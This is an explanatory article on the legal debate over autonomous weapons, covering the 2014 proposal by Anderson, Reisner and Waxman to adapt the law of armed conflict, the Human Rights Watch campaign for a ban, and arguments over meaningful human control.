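# Daniel Reisner, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman on autonomous weapons, and the campaign for a ban

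## What Reisner and his co-authors proposed in 2014

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A few missile-defence systems already nearly fit that description, and more capable weapons may follow. Lawyers, governments and campaigners disagree about what to do with them. One side holds that the rules on how wars may be fought, known as the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, can govern these weapons if states develop those rules with some care. The other side wants new rules that forbid the weapons, or at least restrict them.

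In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, the source of the definition above. The same month the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a preemptive ban, a treaty that prohibits a weapon before it is in general use. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a moratorium instead. In May 2014 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first expert meeting on the subject, and a demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons became one of its main themes. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published later that year, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) rejected the ban, the moratorium and the demand for human control, and proposed their own scheme.

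Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman were American law professors, at American University and Columbia. Daniel Reisner headed the Israeli military's international law department from 1995 to 2004, retired as a colonel and went into private practice, according to IJL's *Daniel Reisner*, a profile by the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. He also helped negotiate and draft Israel's 1994 peace treaty with Jordan. He died in 2026. AAJLJ's *In Memory of Adv. Daniel Reisner* (2026), a notice from the association's American counterpart, is dated 15 July.

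Much of the argument predates Reisner's involvement. Anderson and Waxman had urged the United States and its partners to let codes of conduct evolve gradually out of existing law in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution dated 9 April 2013, the same date as the Heyns report. In February 2014 they took part in an expert forum at the US Naval War College, whose journal then published the papers. In *Readings*, a post announcing their article that September, Anderson and Waxman (2014) wrote that they had "teamed up with our good friend" Reisner for it. The article was addressed to states in general, whereas the essay had been addressed mainly to Washington, and it set out three levels at which rules should develop.

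The three men signed the article jointly without marking who wrote what, and it is the main record of Reisner's view of autonomous weapons. He was a guest on the Lawfare podcast in January 2015, with Waxman as one of the hosts, but the episode summary from Lawfare (2015) mentions targeted killing and the place of morality in legal advice, not autonomous weapons. They don't come up in The Jerusalem Post's interview with him, *Meet the godfather of Israeli experts on international law and war crimes*, either, but two of his complaints there bear on the subject. He thought the choice of which weapons the law bans was rather random, apart from biological and chemical arms, and he thought the rule of proportionality was far too vague to be useful. In a 2009 interview with *Haaretz*, quoted by The Intercept (2018), he said of targeted killing, "International law progresses through violations."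 The 2014 article is less blunt, but it too gives state practice the leading part in making law.

### Automation by small steps

Anderson and colleagues based their proposal on the expectation that armies would arrive at autonomous weapons by automating one function at a time, with no single moment at which someone decides to let a machine choose targets.

They began by narrowing the directive's definition. A landmine arguably fits it if "select" means no more than "triggered", since a mine goes off with no further human decision. They set mines aside and wrote about weapons designed to choose among possible targets. The closest systems in service were the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles or rockets. Human operators switch these systems on, watch them and can override them.

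The article then describes a series of systems with increasing autonomy. In the first, a robot looks for the signature of an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In a later model, the robot initiates the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Later still, the robot fires on its own and refers the decision to a human only when it estimates that civilian damage would exceed a set level. At the highest level of autonomy, humans have almost no role once somebody has activated the system.

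Armies move toward greater autonomy mostly for speed. Other things being equal, the faster system wins, and an aircraft that manoeuvres too fast for a human pilot may need weapons that work at the same pace. Reisner and his co-authors thought speed could also spare civilians, because less can change between identifying a target and hitting it. Their example was Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not loiter long enough, to hit mobile vehicles accurately in a populated area, so commanders asked the United States for armed drones. Another reason, given in the 2013 essay, was that an enemy can jam or hack the link between operator and weapon, and one solution is a weapon that needs no link. Meanwhile, civilian industry was developing much of the underlying technology for cars and surgery, regardless of what armies did.

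Anderson and colleagues expected genuinely autonomous weapons to stay rare for the foreseeable future, and they noted that no weapon of 2014 could judge whether a person was a civilian. They also conceded that people may be unable to predict what a system built on machine learning will do, or even to reconstruct afterwards why it did it. They answered that soldiers already operate equipment whose inner workings they do not understand, and need only know its general capabilities and limits. That answer works better for a missile, whose path a gunner can predict without understanding its electronics, than for a system that learns, whose behaviour may be impossible to foresee.

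### When a weapon is illegal in itself

The legal analysis distinguishes between the lawfulness of a weapon and the lawfulness of its use. Some weapons are unlawful per se, meaning they are illegal by nature however they are used, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use illegally. States are supposed to determine whether a weapon is lawful before they field it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to carry out a weapons review, a legal check on any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party. Reisner and his co-authors, a group that included former officials of both governments, pointed out that both militaries nonetheless run similar formal reviews. They added that neither state seemed to have taken an official position on how far Article 36 binds non-parties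 as customary law.

Three tests decide whether a weapon is unlawful per se. The 2013 essay had listed only the first two.

- *Indiscriminate by nature.* A weapon fails if, in the use for which its makers designed it, nobody can aim it at a specific military target. That someone could misuse it against civilians is not enough, since that is true of nearly every weapon.
- *Unnecessary suffering.* A weapon fails if it is of a nature to inflict needless injury on combatants. The standard example is a shell filled with glass shards, which surgeons cannot find with X-rays.
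- *Uncontrollable effects.* A weapon fails if its users cannot contain the harm it does. Biological weapons are the model case, because a virus spreads wherever it can.

Reisner, Anderson and Waxman concluded that autonomy alone does not make a weapon fail any of these legal tests. A system is not indiscriminate by nature if its designers can give it reliable enough targeting parameters and it can act on them to strike specific targets as discriminately as the law would require of a soldier. The test of unnecessary suffering depends on what the munition does to a body, regardless of who or what chose the target.

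It is less clear whether autonomous weapons pass the test of uncontrollable effects. A critic could object that a machine running on probabilistic software is uncontrolled by definition, because nobody can predict its every decision. Anderson and colleagues answered in a footnote that the rule concerns uncontrolled effects, not an uncontrolled weapon. This reads the rule correctly but doesn't fully answer the objection. If nobody can predict which targets a weapon will choose, its effects are predictable only so far as something else limits them, such as its range, its munitions, the time it may operate or the place where a commander releases it.

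The conclusion also clears autonomy only as a feature, so every actual weapon must still pass its legal review. In 2013, Anderson and Waxman had described a system they would expect to fail. It might be built in Russia or China for use in crowded cities, and it would shoot at whoever was firing a weapon, with no means of taking civilians into account. They warned that such a machine would be much easier to build than a lawful one.

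### The rules on use

Once a weapon has passed those tests, each use of it must also comply with three rules of the law of targeting. *Distinction* requires attackers to use reasonable judgement in the circumstances to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. *Proportionality* requires them to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm, and forbids an attack if the harm would be excessive. *Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. The law judges a commander's precautions by what the commander knew at the time.

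Anderson, Reisner and Waxman argued that whether an autonomous weapon can satisfy these rules depends largely on where it is used. An uncrewed fighter aircraft that finds and attacks targets by itself could easily meet the requirement of distinction against enemy military aircraft over the open ocean, where there are hardly any civilians to confuse with the enemy. They quoted the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, who said that a system with quite a low ability to tell the two apart could be lawful in such a place. Proportionality is nearly as easy to satisfy there, because there is almost no civilian harm to weigh against the military gain, and the commander has taken the main precaution by choosing that location. A system that shoots down rockets is in a similar position even near a town, because its targets are machines, although the 2013 essay cautioned that missile defence can still misidentify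 a target or hurt bystanders.

If the same aircraft attacks fighters on the ground in a city, it has to distinguish them from residents, some of whom may be standing beside them. It has to assess whether killing a particular fighter justifies the likely harm to people nearby, and it may have to break off an attack already under way because a family has come round the corner. Using the aircraft in the city may be plainly unlawful, even though using it with the same software over the ocean was lawful.

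Reisner, Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that autonomous weapons would have difficulty complying with the law in cities. On proportionality, they admitted that "there is no accepted formula that gives determinate outcomes in specific cases", which is close to what Reisner told the Jerusalem Post. American targeting officers sometimes use software to estimate likely civilian casualties, but they must still compare that estimate with the military advantage themselves. Anderson and Waxman had explained in 2013 that to program the whole judgement, engineers would have to assign values to targets and to categories of human beings, calculate probabilities from the context and set a threshold for "excessive", and that they were then a long way from doing so even in concept. In 2014 the three writers left open whether anyone ever would. Taking precautions might be even harder where civilians are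 present, because a fully autonomous machine would have to anticipate conditions that human planners now work out beforehand.

Reisner, Anderson and Waxman did not treat these difficulties as fatal, partly because a state could field a lawful weapon without solving them. The 2013 essay suggested that responsible states would start with hard rules, such as barring a weapon from firing, or requiring it to seek approval, if it detects anyone within a set distance of the target. Such a rule would prevent many lawful attacks, but the weapon would never have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

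The other is that a person still decides whether to use the weapon. Anderson and colleagues distinguished a commander's decision to deploy a system, including its settings, from the decisions the system makes afterwards. Before deployment the commander has to consider how likely civilians are to be present, what the weapon can and cannot do, and what the attack is worth, so a human does much of the legal analysis even when the weapon is autonomous. Precautions in particular belong mostly to planning. They thought a machine so independent that it escaped such planning was "a long way away, if not entirely fanciful". The argument is strongest for a weapon with a short task in a place the commander knows well, and it weakens as the weapon travels further or stays out longer, because the commander then knows less about what it will encounter.

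### Three levels of rules

Reisner, Anderson and Waxman argued that existing law could apply to autonomous weapons, but they thought it still needed work and that there was a brief chance to do that work before armies fielded the weapons in large numbers. They proposed that states, armed forces and industry develop rules at three levels in parallel.

An international instrument would eventually stand at the top. At a minimum it would confirm that the existing rules of war govern autonomous weapons, that these weapons are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. It could go much further and specify what information commanders need, and what questions they must ask, before they deploy such a system. It might also set design standards. Reisner and his co-authors suggested, more as possibilities than demands, a human override or "kill switch", a self-neutralising mechanism, and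 a minimum quality of sensor for any weapon that will have to tell soldiers from civilians. They also left the form of the instrument open. States could write a new treaty or add a protocol to the CCW, but Reisner and his co-authors leaned towards an expert manual like the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, in which lawyers invited by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre set out how international law applies to cyber warfare. For autonomous weapons, they wanted states to take a more direct part and to endorse the result.

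The middle level is national. Each country, especially those developing these weapons, would adopt its own rules on their design and deployment. Much of the detail would have to stay secret, but governments should publish their general policies and share good practice, as the United States had begun to do with its 2012 directive. Anderson and Waxman had argued in the earlier essay that the United States must resist its habit of secrecy if it wanted to help shape what other states came to regard as acceptable.

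The lowest level consists of the companies that build the weapons and the armed forces that would use them. Companies need to know what they should and should not develop, while armed forces need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Lawyers would work with the engineers from the start of a project, because engineers can use a legal requirement only if they can test it. Reisner and his co-authors borrowed a Pentagon advisory board's phrase, saying that requirements should be "testable, quantifiable, measurable, and reasonable". They also cited a Red Cross expert meeting which had found that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous systems. Their scheme therefore had no standard way to produce the evidence a weapons review would need.

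Reisner and his co-authors wanted governments to talk informally first, compare their reviews and tests, and converge on common standards as the technology matured. A treaty or manual would then largely record what states were already doing. They thought states were unlikely to comply for long with an instrument that did not reflect their own practice, and that formal negotiations begun too early tended to lock governments into rigid positions. Both reasons reflected the difficulty of drafting rules for machines nobody had seen, since standards written in 2014 would have to suit, or adapt to, systems ten, twenty or thirty years away.

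Reisner, Anderson and Waxman wanted rules in place before the weapons spread, yet the international instrument was to codify what states had learned while developing them, over what the article's abstract calls a long period. During that period, restraint would come from the existing law of armed conflict and from weapons reviews, which each state conducts itself and can largely keep from public view. Convergence also depends on states sharing enough about their weapons for others to learn from, and the states with the most to share have the strongest reasons for secrecy. Reisner and his co-authors recognised this conflict and asked for as much openness as security allowed. They proposed no body to check the quality of states' reviews, and no deadline for moving from informal talks to something binding.

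## The dispute with Human Rights Watch over a ban

Human Rights Watch wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone had built a fully autonomous one. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, published jointly with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, started from the same rules of distinction and proportionality that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman later relied on. Human Rights Watch predicted that fully autonomous weapons could obey neither rule. They would not be able to tell soldiers from civilians well enough, especially where fighters wear no uniform, because that often requires judging a person's intentions. They also would not be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which Human Rights Watch regarded as a human judgement that no programmer could reduce to numbers.

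Human Rights Watch also feared the loss of restraints that lie outside the law. Robots would not hold their fire out of compassion, as soldiers sometimes do, or mutiny against an autocrat who ordered them to shoot his own people. Replacing soldiers with machines might also make wars easier to start. And if a robot killed civilians unlawfully, a court would struggle to hold its commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible. Human Rights Watch called this an accountability gap, and expected it to deny victims justice and make the law less of a deterrent.

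Human Rights Watch called for a treaty absolutely prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and for national laws to the same effect. It classified weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a person directs each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets under a supervisor who can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. The proposed ban covered the last kind, as well as weapons whose supervision was merely nominal. Many experts expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years. Steve Goose, who directed the organisation's arms division, urged states to act early because countries that had invested in the technology would be harder to persuade to give it up.

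In April 2013 a coalition of nongovernmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the same demand. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that the organisation coordinated it. The Campaign resembled the earlier coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions, which had both led to treaties.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual* and chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote the most detailed early legal reply to Human Rights Watch. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), he accused the organization of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. His example was the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired towards cities in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Those attacks were illegal because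 the missiles could not reliably hit any military target there, but Iraq could lawfully have fired the same missiles at troops in open desert.

By the same reasoning, even a machine that cannot recognise civilians could be lawful where there are none, if its users can confine it there, for instance by its range or by pre-programmed boundaries. Schmitt also accepted that a weapon built for use in cities would be indiscriminate by nature if it could not tell civilians from combatants there.

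Schmitt was right about the law as it stood, and Anderson and colleagues followed much the same analysis a year later. But his point is a weaker objection to the proposed treaty, because states can prohibit a weapon that existing law allows. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind, without having agreed that such lasers were already illegal. Human Rights Watch could therefore have accepted his point and still asked for a ban, though it would have had to rely less on claims about what the machines could never do and more on what would happen once armies owned them.

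Human Rights Watch published its full rejoinder, *Making the Case*, with the Harvard clinic in December 2016. It rebuts 16 contentions by critics and expands *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots*, a May 2014 paper with 12 arguments. The 2014 paper predates the article by Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, so it could answer only Anderson and Waxman's earlier work. *Making the Case* cites the three-author article under four headings: lawful use in places without civilians, weapons reviews, regulation as an alternative to a ban, and whether states would comply with a ban. It responds only to the 2013 essay when discussing whether a ban is premature.

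The two sides disagreed about proportionality partly because they disagreed about technology. Schmitt suggested that humans could fix in advance how much civilian harm an autonomous weapon may cause when it attacks, say, a tank. They would set the limit very low, and software could raise it if the weapon found a concentration of tanks, or a tank heading towards the front. Human Rights Watch answered that an attack must be proportionate at the moment of the strike, and that a commander who decides this at launch is relying on a programmer's forecast of situations neither can foresee. Nobody had a working system that could settle the disagreement, and Schmitt himself thought machines unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future.

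The argument about emotion depended on how soldiers behave. Schmitt pointed to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur, where unchecked emotion had led to atrocity. He also cited the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Anderson and colleagues added that much of the law of armed conflict exists to curb the effects of soldiers' fear, anger and desire for revenge.

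Human Rights Watch granted that this had some merit, but cited research on soldiers' reluctance to kill, including interviews from the Second World War which suggested that only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops usually fired at the enemy. That research concerns enemy fighters, and Human Rights Watch assumed that soldiers would be even more reluctant to shoot civilians. Both sides cited real behaviour, but neither could show whether emotion saves more civilians than it kills. The argument about autocrats does not depend on that answer, since it requires only that some troops would refuse. Schmitt's examples of atrocity do not rebut it, and Anderson and colleagues did not address it.

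### Where a ban would draw its line

Anderson and colleagues also objected, more practically, that no ban could separate an autonomous weapon from a highly automated one. Suppose an army guards a base with an armed turret. The turret detects an approaching vehicle, classifies it as hostile and alerts an operator, who has ten seconds to veto the shot. The ban would permit this weapon as long as the supervision is real. An engineer then changes the software so that the turret fires without waiting for the operator. An inspector would see the same gun and sensors as before, but the weapon is now prohibited. The army could make the change on the day a war begins and reverse it afterwards.

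The army could make the operator's veto nearly meaningless without changing the software, by assigning one operator to forty turrets or training operators never to overrule the machine. Human Rights Watch had anticipated this with its clause on nominal oversight, which Anderson and colleagues left out when they quoted the proposed ban. The clause covers an overworked operator in principle, but somebody still has to decide how much supervision counts as real, and an outsider would need to know how the army staffs and runs the weapon to judge that.

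Anderson and colleagues concluded that states could easily evade a ban. States that refused to join, or joined and cheated, would gain a clear advantage in the technology. States that complied would give up weapons that might aim more accurately than soldiers and harm fewer civilians.

Human Rights Watch replied that treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last. The states that banned landmines were still debating what counted as one at their final conference. This is a fair answer to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't help an inspector. An inspector can find and count landmines, whereas the turret's forbidden feature is a few lines of code. Human Rights Watch said that a treaty would forbid states to convert other autonomous technology into weapons, but didn't explain how anyone would detect the conversion. The treaty on blinding lasers is a partial precedent. As Anderson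 and colleagues noted, it covers only lasers specifically designed to blind, so states will evidently accept a ban that depends on a designer's purpose, though a purpose is no easier to inspect than software.

The ease of reprogramming counts against both regulation and a ban. Human Rights Watch used it against regulation, warning that a repressive government or an armed group could acquire a lawful weapon and override the limits its makers had programmed. The "kill switch" that the 2014 article suggested as a possible design standard would be open to the same tampering. Human Rights Watch also argued that a total ban is easier to enforce, since monitors would not have to judge whether each use had complied with some condition. But monitors would still have to establish that the weapon was fully autonomous, which Anderson and colleagues thought an observer could not do. *Making the Case*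 cites their article on other points but does not answer this one.

Human Rights Watch expected the stigma created by a ban to influence even governments that never signed it, as it believed had happened with other prohibited weapons. It also thought any advantage from autonomous weapons would be brief, because they would become cheap and spread, leaving every state worse off after an arms race. Earlier treaties show that campaigners can win bans that opponents had called impossible, but they are weaker evidence that the leading military powers will join. In November 2016 Human Rights Watch listed 14 states in favour of a ban, including Pakistan, Egypt and the Holy See. The list did not include the United States, Israel or any other of the seven countries it had named in 2012 as involved in developing the technology.

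Human Rights Watch had a better answer to the objection that a ban would deprive civilians of protection. A remotely operated weapon can carry the same sensors and keep its operator just as safe while a person still decides whether to fire, so neither precision nor the safety of troops requires full autonomy. Remote operation does not work when a human is too slow or the radio link fails. Where a human is too slow, Human Rights Watch recommended automatic defences that follow a fixed sequence in a structured setting. It offered no substitute for when the link fails, because it regarded a weapon beyond any human override as a danger in itself.

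### Deserts, rocket defence and cluster munitions

Schmitt had argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful in places without civilians, as had Reisner, Anderson and Waxman in their 2014 article. Human Rights Watch cited the article for two examples, uninhabited deserts and the interception of rockets. It did not deny that such uses could be legal, but replied that armies would not limit the weapons to them.

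It cited cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, as evidence. Before a treaty banned them in 2008, their defenders argued that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an otherwise empty desert, but armies that had stocks of them used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch also argued elsewhere that a rule limiting where a weapon may be used does not keep it from actors with little regard for human life.

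Here the argument becomes a forecast about governments rather than a legal claim, and the cluster munitions record supports the forecast fairly well. The danger isn't confined to states that ignore the law, since the forces involved included those of the United States and Israel, the two countries whose reviews of new weapons the 2014 article described as highly developed.

The comparison fits some weapons better than others. An armed drone that hunts vehicles in the desert can also hunt them in a town, but an interceptor built to hit rockets in flight is of little use against anything else. The ban also may not have covered Iron Dome, since Schmitt observed that *Losing Humanity* had left automatic missile defences out of its analysis. He himself counted Iron Dome as an autonomous weapon under human supervision, so the two sides were partly arguing about different weapons.

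### Whether weapons reviews are enough

Existing law can make a ban unnecessary only if states' weapons reviews work. Human Rights Watch, citing the British group Article 36, reported that fewer than 30 states were known to have a national review process. Those states followed different standards and had no duty to publish the results, and no international body monitored them. Human Rights Watch knew of no state that had disclosed rejecting a weapon, or had stopped developing one because it failed a review.

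Few states review their weapons, which weakens any argument that relies on reviews alone. The lack of known rejections proves less, because a government that reviews its weapons in secret would probably keep its rejections secret too, and engineers may drop a doubtful design before it is reviewed. But this secrecy also prevents defenders of the review system from showing that it works.

Human Rights Watch cited the 2014 article for the view that reviews make a ban unnecessary. This simplifies the article, because the three-level scheme was partly meant to fix the weaknesses that Human Rights Watch described. But the scheme relied on governments to be open voluntarily, and Human Rights Watch thought it unrealistic to expect them to overcome their habit of secrecy about military technology.

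Human Rights Watch had little interest in improving weapons reviews. In 2016 the United States proposed that the parties to the CCW write a non-binding document describing a comprehensive review process. Human Rights Watch called better reviews a worthy goal but a distraction in that forum, partly because the problem was not specific to autonomous weapons. It also objected that a military review covers only armed conflict, so it would not cover police use of the same machine against a crowd. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict* does not address policing.

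### Who answers for the harm

In April 2015, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published a separate report on the accountability gap. It recommended that states prohibit the weapons to "preempt the accountability gap" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015).

Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot commit a crime, because a crime requires a state of mind as well as an act. A commander who sends out a robot intending it to kill civilians is guilty in the ordinary way, but one who neither intended nor foresaw the killing is not. The doctrine of command responsibility punishes superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. That doctrine is hard to apply to a robot, which cannot commit a crime and may act too fast for anyone to stop. Civil suits are little help to victims either, because governments are generally immune from them,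 and so are American contractors that build a weapon to the military's specifications without misleading it. A no-fault fund could compensate victims without blaming anybody, but Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would set one up, and thought payment alone would not amount to justice.

Schmitt replied that an operator who launches an autonomous weapon where it is likely to cause excessive civilian harm has already broken the law. That covers reckless deployment, but the difficult case is a careful commander whose weapon does something nobody expected. If the weapon mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills a farmer, it creates no new gap in criminal responsibility, because a pilot who made the same reasonable mistake would probably not be a criminal either. It does create a gap when it does something that would be murder if a soldier did it, such as firing repeatedly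 at obvious civilians, and the commander had no reason to expect it.

How often that would happen depends on the reliability of the technology. Whether it would be tolerable is a question of values. Anderson and Waxman argued in 2013 that it would be wrong to give up real reductions in harm just to ensure that there is always a human to hold accountable. Human Rights Watch quoted the passage and answered that accountability is a legal duty which deters future crimes, and that a treaty could make anyone who violated the ban responsible for what the weapon did. In their 2014 article, Anderson and colleagues mentioned the concern about accountability and insisted that the commander is responsible for an operation, but none of their three levels of rules included a way to investigate an unlawful killing or compensate the victims.

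### The argument over distinction in 2025

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025, cites the wide use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. It quotes a prediction, also found in *Making the Case*, that such weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable" difficulties in distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones, and rejects it for much the same reason as Schmitt. It argues that distinction regulates how people use weapons, so it cannot justify a blanket prohibition on existing or near-future autonomous ones. A government could accept that conclusion and still want a ban because it fears proliferation or the accountability gap.

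The article's case is strongest in wars between regular armies, where many attacks target equipment. An anti-tank weapon has to recognise a tank, which is fairly simple for a machine, but it may mistake a civilian bulldozer for one. In the article's analysis, that possibility does not make the weapon illegal. A commander would have to consider how many such vehicles are likely to be in the area, how much destroying the tanks matters, and whether a more discriminating weapon is available. This works if the weapon's mistakes are predictable. According to the article, a reliable system's mistakes should be, but armies would have to establish this by testing.

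The critics' argument that a machine could not read a person's intentions looks weaker on surrender than it did in 2012. The law protects a fighter who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, for instance by dropping a weapon and raising both hands. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines can reliably recognise such gestures and some existing platforms already do. A civilian in a civil war has no equivalent signal. The article treats civil wars separately because fighters there may be hard to tell from the population, and these were the conflicts that worried Human Rights Watch most.

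Wounded soldiers raise a harder problem. Because the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known, it expects less of an artillery crew miles away than of infantry clearing a trench, who can see that an enemy is helpless. If the same standard applies to machines, an army might try to escape blame by fielding weapons that detect very little. The duty to take precautions should prevent this, since, as Schmitt pointed out, attackers must use whatever sensors could feasibly help identify a target. But "feasibly" leaves commanders much discretion, and a state that never fitted a better sensor could say that none was available.

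## The dispute over whether a human must decide to kill

Most arguments over a ban concerned what autonomous weapons could do and how armies would use them. But Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who proposed a moratorium, asked in his April 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when. If it is, he wrote, no other consideration can justify deploying such machines, however competent they become.

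### From a moratorium to a prohibition

Heyns left that question open in 2013. He asked each state to declare its own moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of what he called lethal autonomous robotics. The moratoria would last until states agreed on an international framework, and a panel of experts would report within a year. Unlike Human Rights Watch's ban, which would have settled the question in advance, Heyns's framework might have permitted some of the weapons. He thought a machine that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy one.

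Heyns argued for acting early on the grounds that people know too little about a technology's risks before it exists, and that vested interests may block control once it does. Armies had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and had ruled out attacks. Heyns praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a form of moratorium because it barred the weapons unless officials followed special procedures. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition seeking a permanent ban, also backed him. In *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics*, it urged every country to adopt a national moratorium.

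Anderson and colleagues replied that states did not need to wait for a framework, since the law of armed conflict and weapons reviews already provided one. They also wanted rules to grow out of states' experience of developing the weapons, and a moratorium would stop states from gaining that experience. This is a difficulty for Heyns, who demanded "considerable proof" before any deployment but would have suspended the testing that could supply it. However, he had a good answer on weapons reviews, which was that other states cannot inspect them.

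When he presented the report that May, Heyns said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. By February 2016, he and the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly had recommended, in a joint report on the management of assemblies, that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) quote the recommendation in their memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016).

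Heyns gave his reasons in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He divided the subject into two questions, whether machines *can* target properly and whether they *should*. He concluded that states should forbid fully autonomous weapons even if machines come to target better than people, and admitted that a ban might then lead to more deaths.

Heyns based part of his argument on human rights law, which forbids arbitrary killing. Following the philosopher Peter Asaro, he held that a killing is arbitrary if no human has deliberated about it. He compared autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty, which applies to everyone who meets certain criteria. The judge cannot consider the particular person, and human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as a violation of the right to life. A programmer who writes a targeting rule also decides in advance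 about people in situations the programmer cannot see.

The rest concerned dignity, which Heyns thought even a lawful target keeps. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a badly damaged American bomber. He could lawfully have shot it down, and might have won a medal for it, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns thought that the law must allow a killing in war and that a human being must also think it warranted. In his view, a fully autonomous weapon removes the second requirement, so the target has no hope of mercy.

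This argument fits Stigler's case better than it fits most of modern war. An artillery crew seldom sees the people it kills. Heyns conceded that many targets have no real chance to appeal to anyone's humanity, but relied on the fact that the hope had never been ruled out entirely. That is a weak reason to treat an autonomous weapon differently from a shell fired from twenty kilometres away. The death penalty comparison also has a weakness, because the law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy combatants for belonging to a category, while a judge may not sentence a prisoner to death on that basis.

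Heyns also argued against judging autonomous weapons only by the number of lives they save. He pointed out that human rights law forbids torture even where it would save people, and limits mass surveillance even where it would stop terrorists. His argument is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think killing by machine belongs in the same class as torture.

### What Article 36 meant by human control

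Heyns accepted weapons with some autonomy if they were under "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 introduced that phrase in 2013, when it began calling for such control over each individual attack. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out what this might involve in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats.

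They started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a button whenever a computer says so, without understanding why, is not in control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" as a placeholder that governments would have to fill in, and suggested what to fill it with:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
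- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the weapon and the place where it will operate;
- human action while that information is still current, with a chance to intervene in time;
- people who answer for what happens.

Much depends on what counts as a single attack. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a column of tanks seen ten minutes ago in a particular valley. The drone chooses which tank to hit first, but the commander knows the target, the place and roughly who else is there. If the commander instead releases the drone over a whole province for a week, with orders to destroy any tank it finds, by the fourth day the commander knows very little about the places where it is firing. Roff and Moyes would require a new human order, and a new legal judgement, for each attack. They worried that without this rule armies would stretch the word "attack" to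 cover a week's campaign. They admitted that the law does not say how long a single attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

Heyns required less control, and thought that programming a weapon and keeping a real power to override it might be enough. If a commander sends a weapon to a place without civilians, he said, it is the commander who has distinguished between soldiers and civilians. The 2014 article had defended the use of autonomous aircraft over the open ocean for much the same reason, so some of the weapons it discussed would meet his standard.

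The American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that "meaningful human control" had won broad support partly because nobody had agreed on what it required. She saw some benefit in the vagueness, but wanted existing humanitarian protections to set a minimum. On that view, a state could not justify using a weapon that is bad at distinguishing civilians from combatants by having an officer approve each shot. Her minimum can also be used against supporters of human control. Requiring a person to control a fast defensive system might weaken existing legal protections if that person makes the system less accurate and more civilians die as a result.

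### Neutral between human and machine

Reisner and his co-authors rejected the idea that human control should come first. They wrote that debate over the rules should stay "scrupulously neutral as between human or machine". They cared how well the "who" or "what" on the battlefield complied with the law. They thought supporters of meaningful human control had mistaken the issue, which was how to reduce the harm of war by the most effective lawful means.

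An army might test a human crew and an autonomous weapon under the same conditions and find that the crew hits the wrong vehicle five times in a hundred and the machine twice. If the tests are a fair guide to the battlefield, a neutral rule would favour the machine. Heyns would still forbid the machine if nobody had meaningful control over it.

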